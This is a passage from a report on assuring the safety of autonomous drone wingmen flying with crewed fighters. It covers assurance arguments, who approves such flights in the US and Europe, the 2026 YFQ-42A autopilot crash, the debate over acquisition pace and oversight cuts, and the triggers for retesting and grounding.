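*Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a study for NASA, points out that current assurance relies on automation handing control to a person when something goes wrong. An uncrewed wingman has nobody aboard to take over, so the fourth sub-claim has to provide the assurance that this handover otherwise would.

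Doubt about the argument can matter more than the calculated accident rate. Suppose the engineers are 99% sure of each of the six sub-claims, and their doubts are independent. They can then be only about 94% sure that all six hold. If all six hold, the chance of a collision is one in a million per flight. If any of them is false, suppose the chance is one in 1,000. The overall chance is

0.94 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.06 × 1/1,000,

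or roughly 60 in a million. Nearly all of that comes from the 6% chance that the argument is wrong, so engineers would gain more by testing the weakest assumption than by refining the one-in-a-million figure.

An assurance case can also fail because its writers already believe the conclusion. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had missed serious fire hazards, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service was safe. A programme can reduce this risk by paying someone outside the team to try to refute each sub-claim.

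*Beyond Human Error*, a research summary from the Naval Postgraduate School, gives a more pessimistic assessment of the methods themselves. It describes the safety of autonomous systems as an open problem and finds that no current method links a property wanted of the whole team, such as never colliding, to software requirements that engineers can formally verify. The links between the rows of the table and the claim above them therefore depend on judgement, which is a good reason to show them to people who might disagree.

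### Who gives permission

An American teaming flight needs several approvals, and each answers a different question.

The airworthiness authority decides whether the aircraft is fit to fly. Department of the Air Force policy requires an airworthiness assessment and approval before an aircraft's first flight for the service. Engineers tailor the criteria in a handbook, MIL-HDBK-516, to the aircraft and report how far the aircraft meets them. According to *Fundamentals of USAF Airworthiness Process*, a technical authority approves the criteria and the compliance report, and signs the flight release or type certificate. A U.S. Air Force bulletin requires the approval to identify every configuration it covers and how each will be used, so an approval for solo flight shouldn't be treated as covering formation flight.

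A test safety board reviews the particular test. *The Air Force Flight Test Center Test Safety Review Process*, an older guide from the Flight Test Safety Committee, describes the method. Planners list the hazards the test creates and the procedures that reduce them, and the board then rates the risk of the whole test or of individual test points. Under Air Force Test Center rules, the test execution authority, an official separate from the board, must explicitly accept that risk.

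The risk rating affects how senior the approving official is. At the 96th Test Wing, which leads Emerald Flag, a squadron commander can approve a low-risk test. Air Force Test Center (2020) rules moved this power down from the group commander. The change saves time on routine flights, but an optimistic rating can leave the decision to someone closer to the people who have a schedule to keep.

The risk that remains after all the safety measures is called residual risk, and a named official has to accept it. In US acquisition programmes, the programme manager can accept a medium or low risk, a programme executive officer accepts a serious one, and the service's acquisition executive accepts a high one. If analysts call a collision with the lead aircraft "improbable", it is a medium risk under MIL-STD-882E and the programme manager can accept it. If they call it "remote", the decision goes to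 the programme executive officer. A disputed choice between these two words can therefore determine whether the programme manager, who is responsible for delivering the aircraft, also accepts the risk to somebody else's pilot.

A rule in a U.S. Air Force bulletin guards against this for contractor-run aircraft. In events other than fielding, someone equal in rank to the official accepting the risk represents the command responsible for the exposed people. The same rule would suit every teaming flight, with the representative coming from the fighter pilot's command.

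The team also needs separate permission to use the airspace. The military decides who flies inside an active military range. Outside it, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) protects other traffic, and its restrictions applied to the CCAs' flight from Nevada to Florida. FAA approval addresses the risk to airliners and people on the ground, but doesn't establish that the wingman is safe beside its lead. An aircraft designed to choose its own targets would also need the senior review under Directive 3000.09.

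Each official could reasonably approve their own part while assuming that another had checked the formation. The test execution authority is best placed to prevent this by asking for the whole assurance case instead of a list of signatures.

### How European practice differs

The European Defence Agency publishes common military airworthiness requirements (EMARs), which closely follow the EU's civil rules. They apply only where a country adopts them, and each country's military authority issues its own approvals. A NATO standard for fixed-wing drones, STANAG 4671, provides technical criteria, but its early text excluded aircraft whose actions the crew cannot predict. That exclusion could cover much of the behaviour that makes mission autonomy useful.

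Britain requires a safety case for its military aircraft and makes named commanders, called duty holders, personally responsible for keeping the risk to life tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The American system gives more of this responsibility to officials who buy aircraft. The British arrangement is probably better for teaming, because the duty holder who accepts the risk also commands the pilot who faces it. If the fighter and the wingman belong to different commands, however, two duty holders have to agree.

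Military aircraft are outside the EU's civil safety rules, which divide civil drone flights into three groups. Low-risk flights need no individual permission, riskier ones need an authorisation based on a risk assessment, and the riskiest need a certified aircraft and operator. For large airliners, European certification sets a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for each failure condition. A civil applicant who falls short has to show equivalent safety by other means. Military officials, unlike civil ones, can accept the shortfall because the mission is important, and in wartime they may have good reason to.

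An American approval doesn't give a CCA the right to fly in Europe. Military aircraft need a foreign country's permission to enter its airspace, and that country would have to decide how much of the American evidence to trust.

### The crash of 6 April 2026

In 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed soon after taking off from an airport in California. The aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), issued the same day, reported no injuries and a pause in flight tests. Ground tests continued while the company and the Air Force jointly reviewed the crash, which they traced to the autopilot's miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity.

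David Alexander, who runs the company, told Aviation Week that this was a new autopilot for hard manoeuvring, of a type called non-linear inversion. This type of autopilot uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to calculate which control movements should produce the desired response. The model needs the correct weight and balance. If the software overestimates the weight by 20%, it commands 20% too much lift, and a command for 1 g produces 1.2 g. If the centre of gravity is six inches further back than the software calculates, 10,000 pounds of lift adds an unexpected 5,000 foot-pounds that pushes the nose up.

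Sensor feedback normally corrects small errors like this, but just after take-off an aircraft is slow and has little height in which to recover. The public accounts don't explain which way the calculation was wrong or how it caused the crash.

General Atomics' standard autopilot has flown close to 700,000 sorties. The new one had flown about 43, by Alexander's count. Even 42 flights without a crash would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 7% of flights end in a crash. The standard autopilot's record does not measure how reliable the new calculations are.

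Several earlier steps could have caught the fault. In STPA, analysts consider what happens when a controller's model of the aircraft is wrong, and that model obviously includes weight and balance. The analysis should have led to a requirement for an independent check. For example, the software could compare its own figures with the measured weight and the fuel on board before take-off, and block take-off if they disagreed.

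Simulation and hardware-in-the-loop testing probably offered the best chance of catching the fault before flight. Engineers can run the flight computer through every fuel load on the ground and compare its outputs with a separate calculation. If the fault arose only from a combination of conditions found in flight, a simpler backup autopilot might still have saved the aircraft. A safety filter on the mission autonomy would not have helped.

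The choice of a desert airport protected people on the ground. A company spokesman said that established procedures and safeguards had worked as intended, which is fair with respect to those people, but a crewed fighter 500 feet away would have had much less protection.

The fault was in the autopilot. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are separately developing the mission autonomy, the software that chooses tactics. The crash is therefore weak evidence about that software, but it matters for teaming because every company's mission autonomy on that airframe depends on the same autopilot.

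General Atomics changed the software, and unnamed "technical authorities" endorsed the changes. Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* dates the first flight after the pause to 20 May, 44 days after the crash and the day before the company announced the flight. Trevithick reported that aircraft of this type were flying beside crewed fighters by September.

The public explanation of the cause may be correct, but it comes entirely from the manufacturer and its customer, both of which wanted to resume flying. The Air Force published its investigators' account of the Reaper crash at Kanoya, and a similar account here would let other wingman makers check their own autopilots for the same mistake.

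### The dispute over pace

Col. Timothy Helfrich, who runs the purchase, said that the response to the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". He said the programme was set up to learn, even by "failing forward". Alexander said, "The customer says move quick, and we're moving quick." During the pause, the Air Force's experimental unit kept flying the other design, the YFQ-44A.

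The argument is sound for a prototype flying alone over a desert, because a fault found there destroys an aircraft, whereas the same fault found in a squadron could kill a pilot. It is weaker once a crewed lead joins the test, because the test then puts a person at risk. The timing of the production decision also weakens it. Scanlon (2026), in *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*, reported the decision on 18 June, four weeks after the YFQ-42A flew again and more than three months before a fighter pilot first directed a CCA. The Air Force can still correct software in aircraft it has already bought, but adding a missing sensor or a second flight computer is much harder.

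The US Congress's audit office, GAO, has made a broader version of this criticism. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of 40 programmes entered the Pentagon's rapid acquisition route between 2018 and 2025 with immature technologies. GAO wants such programmes to start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed. The finding applies to the CCA only by analogy, because the report does not assess the CCA separately and the CCA prototypes were in a traditional-route phase whose stated purpose is to mature technology and reduce risk.

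The Pentagon office that independently checks these programmes has also shrunk. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that reduced the office's civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that he wanted to save $300 million a year and remove bureaucracy that slowed the delivery of weapons.

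GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but left staff with more programmes than they could handle, including some outside their expertise. Staff also feared that the services could use the rapid route to avoid certain tests. The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some removals were harmless because the programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. The Office of Senator Warren's *Final Letter on GAO review of DOTE* (2026) stresses that DOT&E has also lost the senior civilian posts that had put it on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapon programmes.

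GAO identified a risk from the cuts, but not a dangerous aircraft that reached a squadron because of them. Helfrich can cite a fault that the programme found and fixed within seven weeks. This evidence is not enough to determine whether CCAs are safe beside people. In a separate review of test policy, GAO recommended involving testers when a programme first plans its purchases. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the review's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. The XQ-58A shows why early involvement matters, because its hazard analysis came too late to change the design. The CCA programme could keep its pace and still base each decision to fly closer to a crewed aircraft on test results instead of a date.

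### When an approval lapses

An approval covers specific aircraft for specific uses. An older U.S. Air Force bulletin requires a new airworthiness assessment when an aircraft's design, use, flight envelope or service life changes, with deeper independent review when more is at risk.

An early assessment of the Navy's MQ-25, a carrier-based drone that refuels other aircraft, relied on Boeing's flights of a prototype. DOT&E judged the assessment inadequate for a production decision because the later aircraft had a different internal structure, fuel system and network, and the fleet would use another company's ground station. DOT&E also had not observed the flights.

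| Change | What may no longer be true | Retests before close formation |
|---|---|---|
| Mission autonomy update | When the wingman turns, and how often the filter corrects it | All earlier simulator cases, the flight computer, then join-ups with a simulated lead |
| Another vendor's mission autonomy | Also its timing, fallbacks and what the pilot expects of it | Every stage from simulation onwards, plus pilot training |
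| Autopilot update | How the aircraft carries out any command | Every fuel and weapon load, braking and overshoot, then a flight with each vendor's software |
| New lead aircraft | Link delay, position errors, jet wash and cockpit display | Link and position measurements at long range, then join-ups from 2,000 feet inwards |
| New mission, weapon or team size | Weight, exits, workload and who has command | A new hazard analysis, then tests of whatever it changes |
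| New ground station | Handovers and the response to a lost link | Handovers and link cuts, with a simulated lead |

Several of these changes are already happening. Collins and Shield AI are integrating the CCA's common software architecture, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reports the first pairing with a crewed lead, an F-22. Evidence from that pairing won't fully carry over to an F-35, because the F-35's stealthy data link is different. Air Force Materiel Command lists August trials of portable control stations for the CCAs.

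Fully retesting every combination of airframe, vendor and fighter after each software update would soon become impossible. Two airframes, six vendors and three types of fighter make 36 combinations, which would require 144 test campaigns a year if every vendor updated its software quarterly. It is more practical to keep the filter, the fallback manoeuvres and the autopilot the same for every vendor and test them most heavily. An update to one vendor's tactics would then need a shorter set of tests, provided that it could not alter those shared parts.

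Someone still has to confirm that the parts work together. Air Force Test Center rules let delegated chief engineers issue flight releases for modifications that comply with the airworthiness handbook. That is sensible for a new bracket or antenna, but an update to an autonomous wingman's tactics could also comply and still make it turn in a way that startles the lead aircraft's pilot. For teaming aircraft, the engineer should also have to show how flight paths differ between the old and new versions.

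Formations that mix software need their own check. The aircraft in the formation that Stassis described all ran one company's software. Two wingmen running different software, or different versions of the same software, could choose exit paths that cross. Each wingman should report its software version when it joins, and the lead should send away any wingman whose version isn't on the approved list.

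### Signs to watch and reasons to stop

Once the team is in service, flight recordings can show whether the assurance case still holds. The most useful things to track are the smallest distance between aircraft during each join-up, how often the filter activates, disagreements between position sources, link dropouts, late commands, and every occasion when a pilot or operator sends a wingman away. Software should collect these data automatically, because the Army's experience with drone accidents shows that commanders don't report everything.

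A programme needs to decide in advance what counts as a change. Suppose the filter corrected 2% of join-ups during testing. Engineers would then expect about two corrections in the next 100 join-ups. Six or more would happen by chance about 1.5% of the time, so six is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. It should not ground the fleet, because if engineers watch 20 independent signs, each with a 1.5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will give a false alarm in about 27% of reviews.

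More serious events should stop close formation immediately, without waiting for a pattern:

- a wingman breaks the separation minimum and nobody can explain why
- the filter fails to act, or the aircraft doesn't follow its command
- a wingman ignores an order to move away
- the software or parts aboard don't match the approved record.

How many aircraft to ground after a fault depends on which parts and software they share. A damaged sensor may affect only one wingman, but an autopilot fault affects every aircraft with that autopilot. It was therefore reasonable to keep flying the YFQ-44A after the YFQ-42A crashed, as long as the two had no relevant code in common. A fault in mission autonomy software could affect both designs, and a single grounding could stop every wingman in a fleet that depends on one vendor. Commanders will then be under pressure to keep flying, especially in a war,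 so they should agree on the conditions for grounding before they need the aircraft.

Before team flights restart, engineers should reproduce the fault, show that their fix removes it, and repeat the tests that the fix affects. If they can't reproduce the fault, the wingmen could return to solo flight over an empty range, away from crewed aircraft, while engineers keep looking for the cause.
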